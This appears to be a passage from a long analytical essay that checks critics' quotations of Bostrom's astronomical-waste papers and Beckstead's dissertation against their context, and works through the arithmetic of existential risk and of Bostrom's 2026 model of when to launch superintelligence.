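Balwit and Belfield disagree about Bostrom's views. Balwit says Bostrom was exploring what follows from a moral theory without endorsing it. Belfield describes the comparison between tiny reductions in risk and thousands of present lives as Bostrom "stating his argument", and says that Bostrom "certainly does think" a posthuman future in space is desirable. If Bostrom never held these views, later philosophers did not need to separate longtermism from them.

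The two replies can both be right about different passages. Bostrom could have explored the utilitarian ranking of priorities without accepting it and still have sincerely wanted humanity to settle the galaxy. But a defender has to choose one reply for each quotation, because the two contradict each other when applied to the same sentence.

It would be unfair to accuse Balwit or Belfield of switching between answers, since each gave one main answer. The earlier warning against treating a group as a single evasive speaker applies to defenders of longtermism too. Brennan's reply doesn't depend on who is right about Bostrom, because even if Bostrom believed every word, a policy analyst may not.

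### "Only a thought experiment"

Balwit's joke about trolleys raises the harder question of when a philosophical argument is evidence of its author's priorities. Brennan notes in Asterisk that the philosophers Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel found that professional ethicists mostly ignore their own conclusions outside the classroom. But Brennan says that effective altruists are unusual because they do act on some of the conclusions, "and there, of course, comes the danger", so the finding is a weaker defence of them than it would be of other ethicists.

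Effective altruists don't follow every argument to its conclusion. They talk of "getting off the crazy train", which means abandoning a line of argument when it recommends something monstrous. Brennan admits that nobody has a principled account of when to do this. Some people work on preventing engineered pandemics and also give a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. So when a philosopher publishes an extreme argument, we need other evidence to know how far that philosopher would act on it. Beckstead has co-written a paper on the paradoxes that come from pairing tiny probabilities with enormous values.

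It also matters whether the argument is a thought experiment. Häggström's lunatic in Germany is one, invented to test a principle, and nobody has to decide what to do about it. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of what $100 would achieve if spent on AI safety is about a choice that real donors make. A philosopher who estimates real costs and probabilities is much closer to giving advice, and can't dismiss a critic by saying that it was only philosophy. But many such arguments compare two options "other things being equal", and other things are rarely equal for a donor. Balwit points out that donations go much further in poor countries, which is why many prominent longtermists have given there.

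The authors' later careers weaken the defence further. Within months of her post, Balwit was helping to run the FTX Future Fund with Beckstead and MacAskill. *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, 2022) set out the team's plan to distribute $100 million that year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and listed the safe development of AI among its areas of interest. The fund made grants worth around $100 million before it closed in November 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*. Beckstead had also worked at Open Philanthropy from 2014. He was later policy lead at the Center for AI Safety and now heads the Secure AI Project, which advocates laws and policies to reduce severe harm from AI.

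Someone who gives away $100 million has to decide what matters most, and years of thinking about the far future would probably affect that decision. Beckstead's dissertation is therefore better evidence about the fund's priorities than it would be if his career had been unrelated to grantmaking. The fund's stated purpose matches the dissertation's main thesis, that the long-term future matters enormously. But the dissertation gives no support to the claim that the fund preferred saving lives in rich countries, which would need evidence from the grants.

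Even the grants may not show why funders made them, since funders with and without much concern for the far future might pay for the same AI research. They would probably disagree about funding a shelter where 500 people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Such a shelter would save almost no one now alive but might save everyone who would come after, so a funder who spent heavily on such shelters would almost certainly be acting for later generations.

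Conduct can also count in an author's favour. Balwit's best evidence about Beckstead is that he gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty as a graduate student living on about $20,000 a year, which is hard to reconcile with indifference to the poor. But he made those donations while writing the dissertation, and he has since directed far larger sums of other people's money, so the later grants are better evidence of his priorities now.

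## Bostrom's astronomical-waste argument and the lines quoted from it

The lines that critics quote from Nick Bostrom come mainly from four papers he wrote between 2002 and 2013. All four are online, so readers can check the quotations. Critics mostly copied his words correctly, but they sometimes left out context that shows how he meant them.

### The argument and its arithmetic

Bostrom (2003) begins *Astronomical Waste* by pointing out that stars are now shining where nobody uses their energy. He argues that an advanced civilisation could use it to support people living worthwhile lives, so every year that humanity delays settling space means fewer such lives, and he tries to estimate how many fewer.

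He mentions a published guess of at least 10^46 lives a century, but sets it aside because it assumes a civilisation could put everything now going to waste to good use, and no known technology comes close to that. His own estimate assumes that people could live as computer simulations. The Virgo Supercluster contains about 10^13 stars. Bostrom borrows an estimate that advanced computers could perform 10^42 operations per second with the energy of one star, and he puts a human brain at 10^17 operations per second or less. The number of minds that could run at the same time is therefore

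10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38.

If each of those minds lives for about a century, a century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10^28 lives a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom supposes that each star could support 10^10 ordinary humans. The supercluster would then hold 10^23 people at a time, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than 10^13 (ten trillion) potential lives. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10^15, but he says the exact numbers don't matter for his purposes as long as they are huge.

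Bostrom thinks preventing extinction matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, because a delay loses only part of the future and extinction loses all of it. He thinks this even though, by the same reasoning, bringing space settlement forward by one second would apparently do more good than any charity ever has.

Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. If the resources of space stayed usable for a billion years and would support the same number of people throughout, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the total. Raising the chance that humanity ever gets there by one percentage point would gain about 1% of the total. Bostrom says "over" 10 million years because galaxies last for several billion years and because a delay loses nothing in the futures where humanity has died out anyway.

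The population figures cancel out when risk is compared with delay. The exchange rate between the two is the same with ten trillion lives a second as with 10^29, so showing that simulated minds are a fantasy doesn't weaken the preference for safety over speed, provided humanity has a very long future of some kind. The figures do matter when safety is compared with something other than speed, such as a malaria charity.

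The argument also fits poorly with Gebru and Torres's claim that longtermism helps to drive the race to build general AI. A standard utilitarian who accepted the argument would wait a million years to reduce existential risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Bostrom wouldn't want humanity to wait forever, since he also counts never developing the technology as an existential catastrophe, but his arithmetic doesn't justify giving up even a little safety to develop it sooner.

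Strictly, "astronomical waste" means the value lost through delay, which Bostrom tells utilitarians to treat as minor compared with the risk of extinction. Many later writers use the phrase for the loss that extinction would bring, so readers may mistake which loss a quotation about "waste" refers to.

### "Priority number one, two, three and four"

Bostrom's best-known sentence from 2003 begins "For standard utilitarians" and concludes that priority "number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. In the Current Affairs essay, Torres dropped the opening words and attributed the ranking to "Bostrom's longtermist framework". Torres marked the removal of the harmless word "consequently" with an ellipsis, but started the quotation mid-sentence without telling the reader that Bostrom was describing the priorities of standard utilitarians.

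Balwit complained about this cut, and she is right on this point because Bostrom repeats the condition. He refers to standard utilitarians twice in the abstract, mentions utilitarians in the heading of the section that contains the sentence, and then gives a different answer for people with a person-affecting view.

Torres's defence, that restoring the condition changes little, also has some merit. Bostrom writes that utilitarians "are not the only ones who should strongly oppose astronomical waste". He says that people who value friendship, noble character or art should oppose it too, if they assume that a person's welfare counts for no less because many other people are also happy, and that a good thing counts for no less because it happens later. He then relaxes both assumptions, arguing that people can still reach the same verdict if they care partly about diversity, which might increase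 more and more slowly as the population grows, or if they discount the future somewhat.

That covers many moral views, and Bostrom is speaking for himself when he says what people who hold them should think. But someone can agree that the waste is an enormous loss without ranking existential risk first, second, third and fourth. A doctor might think it terrible for the universe to stay empty and still believe that her duties to her patients come first. Bostrom allows for this, writing that mixed ethical views "might or might not" lead to the conclusions he draws for utilitarians. So Torres is right that the argument applies well beyond strict utilitarians, but misreports Bostrom by presenting the ranking as unconditional.

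Whether Bostrom accepts the ranking is harder to say. His opening image of suns heating empty rooms suggests that he minds the waste. The best evidence, from ten years later, is mixed. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) reduces the argument to a rule he calls "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He describes it as at best "a rule of thumb", since "there clearly are moral ends other than the prevention of existential catastrophe". This only weakly supports Balwit's claim that he isn't a consequentialist, because a utilitarian can also care about things besides survival.

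But in the same passage he suggests that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" whenever people act out of an impersonal concern for humankind. Quoting that line would have been fairer and would have supported the critics' case nearly as well.

The same page contains the remark about "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Torres presents it as a warning against frittering away resources meant for existential risk. Bostrom warned against frittering away "unrestricted altruism", the willingness to help anyone at all, which is a much broader claim, so the paraphrase makes him sound milder than he was. In the next sentence he added a condition, that existential safety must really achieve many orders of magnitude more good than the alternatives. He named no charity as an example of a feel-good project, and Torres supplied the example of protecting people in poor countries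 from climate change. Peter Singer also took Bostrom to mean donations to the global poor, and called the language harsh.

### The section on people now alive

Critics rarely quote the last section of *Astronomical Waste*, where Bostrom works out what a person-affecting utilitarian should do. He explains in a note that, in practice, such a utilitarian would mainly consider people alive today. Almost anything we do that affects the distant future also changes which sperm meets which egg, so it produces different people and makes no particular future person better or worse off.

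Bostrom first supposes that nobody alive in 2003 will live long enough to benefit from the settlement of space. Sudden extinction would then take an average of about 40 years from each of six billion people, or 240 billion years of life in total. He calls this a large disaster, but "in the same big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease. His conclusion here is more moderate than the famous quotations suggest. Reducing existential risk would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern", and whether a particular person should work on it or on poverty would depend on where that person could do the most good.

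Bostrom then drops the supposition. Superintelligent machines or a cure for ageing might arrive within a few decades, and he thinks it unwarranted to put the chance below about 1%, given how badly people forecast technology. If either arrived, people now alive might live for billions of subjective years. He considers the objection that enormous resources wouldn't make anyone enormously better off, since Bill Gates doesn't seem much happier than many people of modest means. He answers that new technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and that it is far from clear that these lose their value as one gets more of them. If they don't, a 1% chance of a billion years is worth ten million years in expectation, compared with the 40 that an ordinary person has left.

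On these assumptions, extinction again becomes overwhelmingly important, but now it matters whether the people alive today survive until the benefits arrive. Unlike a total utilitarian, a person-affecting utilitarian cares who settles the galaxy, and so has to weigh the risk that people die in a catastrophe against the certainty that many will die of old age while waiting. Bostrom concludes that the total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, whereas the person-affecting utilitarian should give speed real weight.

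This section is evidence that by 2003 Bostrom had worked out what his subject meant for living people, long before anyone accused AI safety advocates of using living people as a cover story. But it doesn't give advocates the argument they might want. If AI won't extend anybody's life, reducing existential risk is one good cause among several, at least at the levels of risk he had in mind. If AI might greatly extend life, people now alive have a reason to want it sooner.

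### "Mere ripples"

The oldest disputed line comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He lists familiar dangers, including car accidents, Chernobyl, both world wars, smallpox, the Black Death and AIDS, and says that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst of these "are mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres quotes the sentence almost in full, including its opening acknowledgement that such events are tragic for the people affected.

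Torres left out the next sentence, in which Bostrom says that these disasters haven't significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or decided the long-term fate of the species. Restoring it doesn't soften the passage, because it shows that Bostrom was measuring catastrophes by their effect on a total, which is what Torres objects to. Torres also adds the Holocaust, which Bostrom didn't name in 2002. The addition is fair, because in 2013 Bostrom included the Holocaust among the events that "fail to register" on a graph of world population.

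In the surrounding paragraph, Bostrom gives a practical reason for the comparison that a reader of the quotation alone would miss. He argues that people learned to deal with wars and plagues by trial and error because somebody always survived to learn from them, and that nobody can learn that way from extinction.

A more serious omission concerns the word "endurable", Bostrom's label for disasters from which humanity could recover. Torres correctly reports that Bostrom puts moderate global warming in this category, but leaves out the caveat that immediately follows. Bostrom says that calling a risk endurable "is evidently not to say that it is acceptable or not very serious", and that a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade would be extremely horrible even though humanity could recover from it. Without this caveat, "endurable" sounds like a judgement that people should put up with the harm.

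### "A giant massacre for man"

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom writes that humanity might recover from the collapse of civilisation, and he calls such a collapse "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres quotes this and later uses it to argue that, for longtermists, "we shouldn't be too concerned" if climate change kills billions, provided civilisation recovers.

Balwit points to the next sentence, where Bostrom says that an existential catastrophe differs in kind from a "mere" collapse, but that as far as our moral attitudes go, "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". This is the clearest case of a cut that changes the meaning. Torres uses the quoted line as evidence of how concerned Bostrom thinks we should be, but Bostrom answers that question in nearly the opposite way in the omitted sentence.

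Still, he says only "perhaps", and he doesn't explain how someone who finds both outcomes unimaginably bad should choose which to prevent. His 2003 argument does give utilitarians a way to choose. The sentence shows that Bostrom wasn't indifferent to massacres, but a critic could still worry about what he would recommend when money is short.

Torres also quotes the essay's discussion of climate change, in which Bostrom says that the economic effects of warming this century "will be completely swamped" by other influences on economic growth. This comparison has nothing to do with the far future, though Torres introduces it as a version of the point that present suffering is tiny next to the value of a colonised universe. Bostrom takes an official British estimate that unchecked warming would do as much harm as permanently cutting consumption per person by 5–20%, calls this a huge harm, and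 compares it with the 860% growth in world output per person during the twentieth century. If the twenty-first century matched that growth, people would end up 9.6 times as rich as at the start, or 7.7 times as rich after a 20% loss from warming.

An economist who doesn't care about the far future could make the same argument. Torres makes a good objection, that an average doesn't show the harm to people in the Maldives whose country disappears, but this is an objection to averages rather than to longtermism. Torres's quotation also omits Bostrom's condition that climate science doesn't change radically, and his earlier remark that the forecasts might well justify a range of policies against warming.

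### A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point

The 2013 paper contains the most extreme number that critics quote. Bostrom starts modestly. If a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, there are at least 10^16 lives to come. A reduction in existential risk of 10^-8, or a millionth of a percentage point, then saves 10^8 lives in expectation. He goes on to a much larger future of simulated minds, with 10^54 years of life, which makes 10^52 lives of a century each. He gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being right, which leaves 10^50 expected lives. A reduction in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point is 10^-20, and

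10^50 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives.

Bostrom, however, says the reduction is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. His own assumptions give a figure ten billion times larger. Torres repeats the 10^20 without noting the error, and also turns the 10^54 years of life into 10^54 "conscious beings", which overstates their number a hundredfold. Neither mistake changes the argument's conclusion, even though the first is an error by a factor of ten billion.

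Torres left out Bostrom's assumptions. Bostrom says beforehand that he won't try to settle which moral theory is right and will consider a simplified version of one important class of theories, in which the value of lives adds up regardless of when they take place or whether the people already exist. He introduces his conclusion with "one might consequently argue", and in a note he warns of unresolved problems in such theories, particularly with infinite values and extremely small chances. The warning is important because the calculation depends entirely on an extremely small chance. But he put it in a note, declined to discuss it, and then recommended maxipok partly on the strength of the calculation, so he was doing more than exploring somebody else's theory.

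Torres draws a stronger conclusion than Bostrom's text does. According to Torres, in Bostrom's example "the morally right thing is obviously to sacrifice billions" of living people for a tiny reduction in risk. Bostrom compares the value of reducing risk with the value of saving a billion lives and doesn't discuss killing anyone. A strict consequentialist may see no deep difference between failing to save people and sacrificing them, but most other people do, and Bostrom had just declined to commit to any one theory. He also remarks that saving a billion people would almost certainly change existential risk, for better or worse, by enough to outweigh the direct benefit, so on his account people could almost never choose between saving lives and reducing risk as if the two were separate.

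Critics have missed passages that would support their case better. In the same paper, Bostrom writes that "a temporary dip in short-term welfare" might be well worth it for a slightly more efficient use of humanity's long-term potential. That sentence concerns a real trade-off between people living in the near future and people living much later, although Bostrom notes soon afterwards that he has so far been considering existential risk from a utilitarian perspective. In a note, he raises the idea that as people worry more about existential risk, they should worry less about smaller dangers, such as a terrorist attack that kills a few thousand. He offers this as a way to keep governments from exploiting fear to build oppressive security services, but it would still mean caring less about deaths in the present.

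Bostrom also gives reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on adding up future lives. They include loyalty to a shared human project (an idea he takes from the philosopher Robert Adams), a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us, and the strong preferences of people who want humanity to survive. He also suggests that most people alive today would favour such efforts after proper deliberation, even if no one represented future generations. Belfield presents Ord's appeal to what we owe past generations as part of a later and better longtermism, but Bostrom had already made a similar appeal. He spends far less space on these reasons than on the large numbers, so it is understandable that critics remember the numbers.

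### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

Bostrom ended his 2014 book *Superintelligence* by calling the reduction of existential risk "our principal moral priority (at least from an impersonal and secular perspective)". The parenthesis qualifies the claim, as the phrase "for standard utilitarians" did in 2003. More recently he has returned to the perspective of people now alive and reached a conclusion that surprised many who knew his earlier work.

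Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares humanity to a patient considering dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of ageing and illness, and a superintelligence that did what we wanted might prevent most of those deaths. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, only more slowly.

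In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in any year, and at that rate would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

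which holds for any x below about 97%. Almost everything depends on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left and not 40, the highest acceptable risk would fall to one in three. In 2003, too, Bostrom's advice to people now alive turned on whether technology would greatly extend their lives.

The choice in this model is to launch now or never, but in reality people can wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom finds that the best time to wait is

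t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. When the expression inside the brackets is one or less, the formula recommends launching at once. Otherwise, people should wait until another year of ordinary deaths would cost as much as another year of safety research would gain. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the wait is a little over nine years.

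These waits are probably too short. The model uses the same death rate at every age, so an average of 40 remaining years means that 2.5% of people die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are young or middle-aged. With 0.8% in the formula, the eight-month wait lengthens to about eleven years. Bostrom tries a far lower death rate in one of his more elaborate models, but the best pause grows only moderately. He attributes this partly to the assumption that safety research makes most of its gains soon after the dangerous system exists, and partly to a discount on later benefits.

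That assumption about safety research also leads to his main practical suggestion. Before general AI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work, so a month of research then improves safety more than a month now. In many of his scenarios, the best course is therefore to move quickly until the system is ready, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for speed, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

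Olle Häggström, who devised the example of the lunatic in Germany, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His reading is fair for the period before general AI exists, when many of Bostrom's scenarios favour going faster than the world would by default, but less fair for the final stage, when Bostrom thinks a short pause could do the most good. Bostrom also says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as moving the work into military programmes or becoming a permanent ban.

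*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not retract the 2003 argument, which Bostrom cites in a note as showing that even very long delays can be best from an impersonal point of view. In a note at the head of the forum version, he explains that he had planned to analyse timing from that point of view as well, but set the analysis aside for length and might never finish it. He also stresses that finding the best timing overall would mean considering other important factors. Quoting the 97% as his considered view of how much risk humanity should accept would therefore be a mistake, as was quoting "priority number one" without its condition. News reports have already simplified the paper somewhat. In November, IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) cited average lifespans of 1,200 to 1,400 years.

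Bostrom's two perspectives lead to very different conclusions about a pause. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, his 2003 reasoning implies that a total utilitarian should accept a ten-year delay that lowers the risk by even a millionth of a percentage point. For people now alive, at actual death rates and with 1,400 years of life at stake, the delay would have to lower the risk by six or seven percentage points, because about 600 million people would die in the meantime. This gives the critics' suspicion some support, since a very long pause for a small gain in safety is much easier to defend by appeal to future generations. But it doesn't show that everyone who wants a pause is thinking of those generations. Many campaigners believe a pause would lower the risk by far more than seven points, and many have never expected to live for 1,400 years.

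## Beckstead's dissertation and the passage on rich and poor countries

Bostrom's 2003 paper mainly compared safety with speed. In his 2013 philosophy dissertation at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead compared improving the far future with more ordinary ways of doing good, such as helping people alive now. Critics mostly quote one paragraph on page 11, about saving lives in rich and poor countries. Torres quoted it accurately but overstated what Beckstead meant.

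### The main thesis

Beckstead's answer is that, from a global perspective, what matters most in expectation is doing what is best for the path along which our descendants develop over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. He calls this path the world's trajectory and pictures it as a set of graphs, with time along the bottom and things such as wealth, technology or happiness up the side. His argument has five steps:

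1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some things that humanity could do would be expected to change the trajectory by an amount that isn't ridiculously small.
4. If the future is worth that much and we can change it by that much, what matters most is doing what is best for the trajectory.
5. Therefore, what matters most is doing what is best for the trajectory.

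Making the future one millionth better would be enough for step 3.

To defend step 2, Beckstead divides history into long periods and makes four assumptions: a period full of good lives is better than an empty one, the value a period adds doesn't depend on what happens in other periods, that value doesn't depend on when the period comes, and a gamble is worth its expected value. Together these let him add up the value of the periods, so if a million good centuries lie ahead, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth ten thousand good centuries.

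Beckstead accepts that the argument fails on a standard person-affecting view, and spends a chapter arguing against such views. He also admits that his assumptions lead to a paradox, because they imply that any chance, however small, of an infinitely good outcome is better than any finite good. He has no solution and recommends ignoring such far-fetched possibilities in practice.

### Ripple effects

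Ripple effects are the indirect consequences of an action that spread to other people and later generations. Beckstead's example is curing a child's blindness. The obvious benefit is a better life for the child, but the parents will also have more free time, the school will spend less on teaching the child, and the child may grow up to be a more productive worker. Everyone who benefits affects other people in turn. If this goes on for long enough, the effects on later generations may be far larger than the benefit to the child.

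Beckstead points out that economists already assume something similar when they expect economic benefits to compound. An extra $1,000 of output that grows by 2% a year becomes about $52,000 after 200 years, when everyone who received the original $1,000 has died.

So far, the argument makes ordinary charity look better than people think. But ripple effects change priorities only if they are much larger for some good works than for others. Beckstead suggests that hospice care and anaesthetics for animals arguably do less for later generations than better computers do.

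Even so, he doesn't advise everyone to try to benefit the far future. A trader may earn more by following a few simple rules than by calculating the expected return on every deal. In the same way, he writes, "maximize predictable benefits to people alive today" may often be better advice than telling people to benefit future generations. Torres leaves this out, although it is directly relevant to how a longtermist should treat the poor.

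### Pages 10 and 11

On page 10, Beckstead asks what people should do differently if he is right. He thinks the answer depends on whether the best ways of helping the far future are broad or targeted. A broad approach, such as better education for talented young people, relies on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. A targeted approach aims at something specific, such as stopping an asteroid. He says nobody currently knows how much ordinary good works affect the far future, or how much of that effect is good.

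The disputed paragraph comes from Beckstead's discussion of broad approaches, where he looks for cases in which ripple effects would change ordinary priorities. His first example is factory farming. Reducing animal suffering would normally be extremely important to anyone who takes it as seriously as human suffering. But Beckstead believes this work has very little effect on the far future, and says he now considers it "much less important" than he used to, relative to other things. This is evidence against reading these pages as purely hypothetical, because he is reporting that the argument changed his own priorities.

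Beckstead then writes that the ripple effects of saving a life may be significantly smaller in a poor country than in a rich one, because richer countries innovate more and their workers are much more productive. He grants that by ordinary humanitarian standards it is about equally important to save lives in either place. But he now finds it more plausible that, "other things being equal", saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important". He presents this as the view he leans toward, not as something he has shown, but "substantially" is a strong word, and readers can fairly take him to believe the claim.

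The reasoning is weak even if one accepts Beckstead's main thesis, that the trajectory of development matters most. He distinguishes changing the trajectory, which makes the future itself better or worse, from speeding up development, which brings much the same future sooner. Innovation and productivity mostly speed up development. Beckstead himself gives the example of Thomas Edison, since somebody else would have invented the light bulb a little later. On Bostrom's arithmetic, reaching the same future slightly sooner is worth almost nothing compared with a better chance of reaching it at all. Innovation can also make the trajectory worse, and Beckstead's list of existential risks includes dangerous future technologies.

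So Beckstead needs a further premise, that extra innovation in rich countries improves the long-run future rather than just bringing it about sooner, and he doesn't defend that premise there. Torres has said that Beckstead drew the correct conclusion from longtermist premises, but a longtermist could accept all five steps and still reject Beckstead's claim about rich countries.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-director of the Cambridge centre that Torres had visited, applied the reasoning to the 12th century in the comments on *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*. It would have favoured saving lives in what is now Turkey, which was then far ahead of war-ravaged Britain in science and engineering. His example shows that the argument isn't tied to today's rich countries. It also shows how unreliable the argument is, because the Industrial Revolution later began in Britain.

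### The quotation and Torres's gloss

Torres's essay in Current Affairs quotes almost the whole paragraph, including "other things being equal", and omits only the opening words, "To take another example". Without those words, readers can't tell that Beckstead had just applied the same reasoning to animals, but restoring them wouldn't make the paragraph any milder. The quotation is much more careful than the treatment of Bostrom's sentence about priority number one.

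Torres misdescribes the passage when introducing it, saying that Beckstead claims "we should actually care more about people in rich countries than poor countries". Beckstead compared the consequences of saving lives in rich and poor countries. He didn't say whom we should care about more or what anyone ought to do. On page 2, he explains that words such as "important" and "better" refer only to good and bad consequences for the world. On page 9, he sets aside special obligations, questions of justice and how much the present generation should sacrifice. Similarly, a hospital that vaccinates its nurses first in an epidemic, so that they can look after everyone else, doesn't care more about nurses. The analogy is imperfect because patients benefit from the hospital's policy, while a person left to die in a poor country would get nothing from the rescue of someone in a rich one.

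Torres also says that Beckstead isn't the only longtermist to have explicitly endorsed this view, and quotes a 2020 interview with Hilary Greaves. Greaves says there is a clear place for transferring resources from the rich West to the global poor, but that "something else may be better still". The quotation doesn't support Torres's claim, because Greaves doesn't say that the something else is saving lives in rich countries. A longtermist would more probably mean reducing existential risk.

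Critics also tend to leave out how tentative Beckstead is. On page 3, he calls his arguments highly speculative and writes, "I don't have great confidence in my thesis, or claim that others should." He says only that it could well be true and that most thoughtful people take it less seriously than they should. On page 12, he declines to discuss at length several empirical questions, including which existential risks are largest and whether the future will be good on balance. In *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, an interview for an institute that works on AI risk, Muehlhauser asked him what he wished he had included in the dissertation. Beckstead answered that he could have defended more thoroughly the claim that humans can have an enormous effect on the distant future, but had feared philosophers would complain that this "isn't philosophy".

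These caveats weaken the passage on page 11 more than the main thesis, which Beckstead defends over several chapters. They are also less reassuring than they look, because someone who maximises expected value and sees a 20% chance that trillions of lives are at stake will often act much like someone who is certain of it.

### The charge of white supremacy

Later in the Current Affairs essay, Torres writes that critics might suggest longtermism supports "what Frances Lee Ansley calls white supremacy", because Beckstead defends prioritising lives in rich countries. Ansley, an American legal scholar, uses the term for a system in which white people hold most of the power and resources, whether or not anybody intends it. Most readers will instead take it to mean the belief that white people are superior, and Torres does little to prevent that reading.

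In Ansley's sense, the charge has some merit. Centuries of colonial rule helped make the rich world disproportionately white, despite exceptions such as Japan and Singapore, and a policy of saving rich-country lives first would add to that advantage. Dylan Balfour, who thinks highly of the dissertation, commented under Belfield's post that the label could apply in this scholarly sense, though not to Beckstead's motives. He had also looked at the surrounding pages and didn't think they changed the meaning much. Another commenter, who had put Torres's short book on a syllabus, argued that such a troubling conclusion called for strong evidence and a warning against neglecting global poverty, neither of which Beckstead supplied. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has his own quarrel with Torres, rejected the charge entirely but conceded that one could reasonably call the paragraph "thoughtless".

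Belfield answered that longtermists aren't committed to giving money to the rich, since they mean to help future generations, who have no vote and no voice. He found it ironic that people who speak up for the voiceless should be accused of white supremacy. This is a reasonable defence of longtermism, but it doesn't address Beckstead's paragraph, which Belfield didn't quote.

The strongest objection to the charge is that there is no sign longtermists have acted on the paragraph. Ó hÉigeartaigh says he has found nothing in longtermist writing that builds on it. Ansley's definition is about who actually holds power and money, and a paragraph that no donor follows doesn't redirect any money. Torres can still argue that the idea would be dangerous if donors adopted it.

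### What it costs to save a life

"Other things being equal" assumes, among other things, that saving a life costs the same in rich and poor countries. A commenter called Garrison pointed out under Belfield's post that it costs orders of magnitude more in a rich country. Donors should therefore still send their money to poor countries unless the ripple effects make up the difference.

Thornley put the cost of saving a life through the best charities, which mostly work in poor countries, at $4,000. Rich countries have already paid for most of the cheap ways of saving lives. Britain's health service has typically been willing to pay £20,000 to £30,000 for an extra year of healthy life, or about £1 million for someone with 40 years left. American transport officials have recently considered safety rules worthwhile if they cost up to roughly $13 million per death prevented. Suppose a donor does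 better than either and saves lives in a rich country for $1 million each.

Count the direct benefit of saving any life as 1, and let R and P stand for the value of the ripple effects in the rich and the poor country. A dollar does more good in the rich country only if

(1 + R) ÷ 1,000,000 > (1 + P) ÷ 4,000,

so 1 + R has to be more than 250 times as large as 1 + P. At $13 million a life, it has to be 3,250 times as large.

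If ripple effects are small, poor countries rank well ahead. If they are far larger than the direct benefit, as Beckstead thinks they may be, the ranking depends on whether R is more than 250 times P. Output per person is a rough guide to that ratio. At market prices, the average American produces more than a hundred times as much as the average person in the Democratic Republic of Congo. That isn't enough to reverse the ranking, but it isn't absurdly far off, and someone who believed that nearly all valuable innovation comes from rich countries could arrive at a ratio above 250.

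So the qualifier makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that a donor should act on the passage on page 11 in practice. A donor who believed in such large ripple effects would also have better options than rich-country hospitals, such as paying for the research directly or funding work on existential risks.

### Beckstead's giving and his career

Julia Wise, who corresponded with Beckstead when he was a graduate student, commented under Belfield's post that Beckstead was giving 10% of his stipend to charities that fight global poverty. On the income of about $20,000 that Balwit reports, that is about $2,000 a year, enough to save one life every two years by Thornley's estimate of the cost. According to the EA Forum, Beckstead also co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can and pledged half of his post-tax income, until retirement, to the most cost-effective organisations fighting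 poverty in the developing world. The two figures may refer to different years, and the pledge doesn't show what he later gave. But someone who thought that donors should put people in rich countries first would be unlikely to make that pledge.

Beckstead's jobs moved steadily away from work on poverty. By the time of Muehlhauser's interview, he had been director of research at Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell, which looks for outstanding poverty charities, and had just joined Bostrom's institute. The EA Forum reports that he oversaw much of the research and grantmaking on global catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy. He became chief executive of the FTX Foundation in November 2021 and ran its Future Fund until the whole team resigned a year later. He later took posts at the Center for AI Safety and the Secure AI Project.

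Beckstead's career makes the dissertation better evidence about both the Future Fund and his own beliefs, since people who merely find an argument interesting don't usually spend the next decade acting on it. His jobs in AI policy are weaker evidence than his earlier ones, because someone who was simply afraid of dying in an AI catastrophe might have taken them too. The grants at Open Philanthropy also had to satisfy colleagues who had their own reasons for making them. And the dissertation is now thirteen years old, so he may have changed his mind about parts of it.

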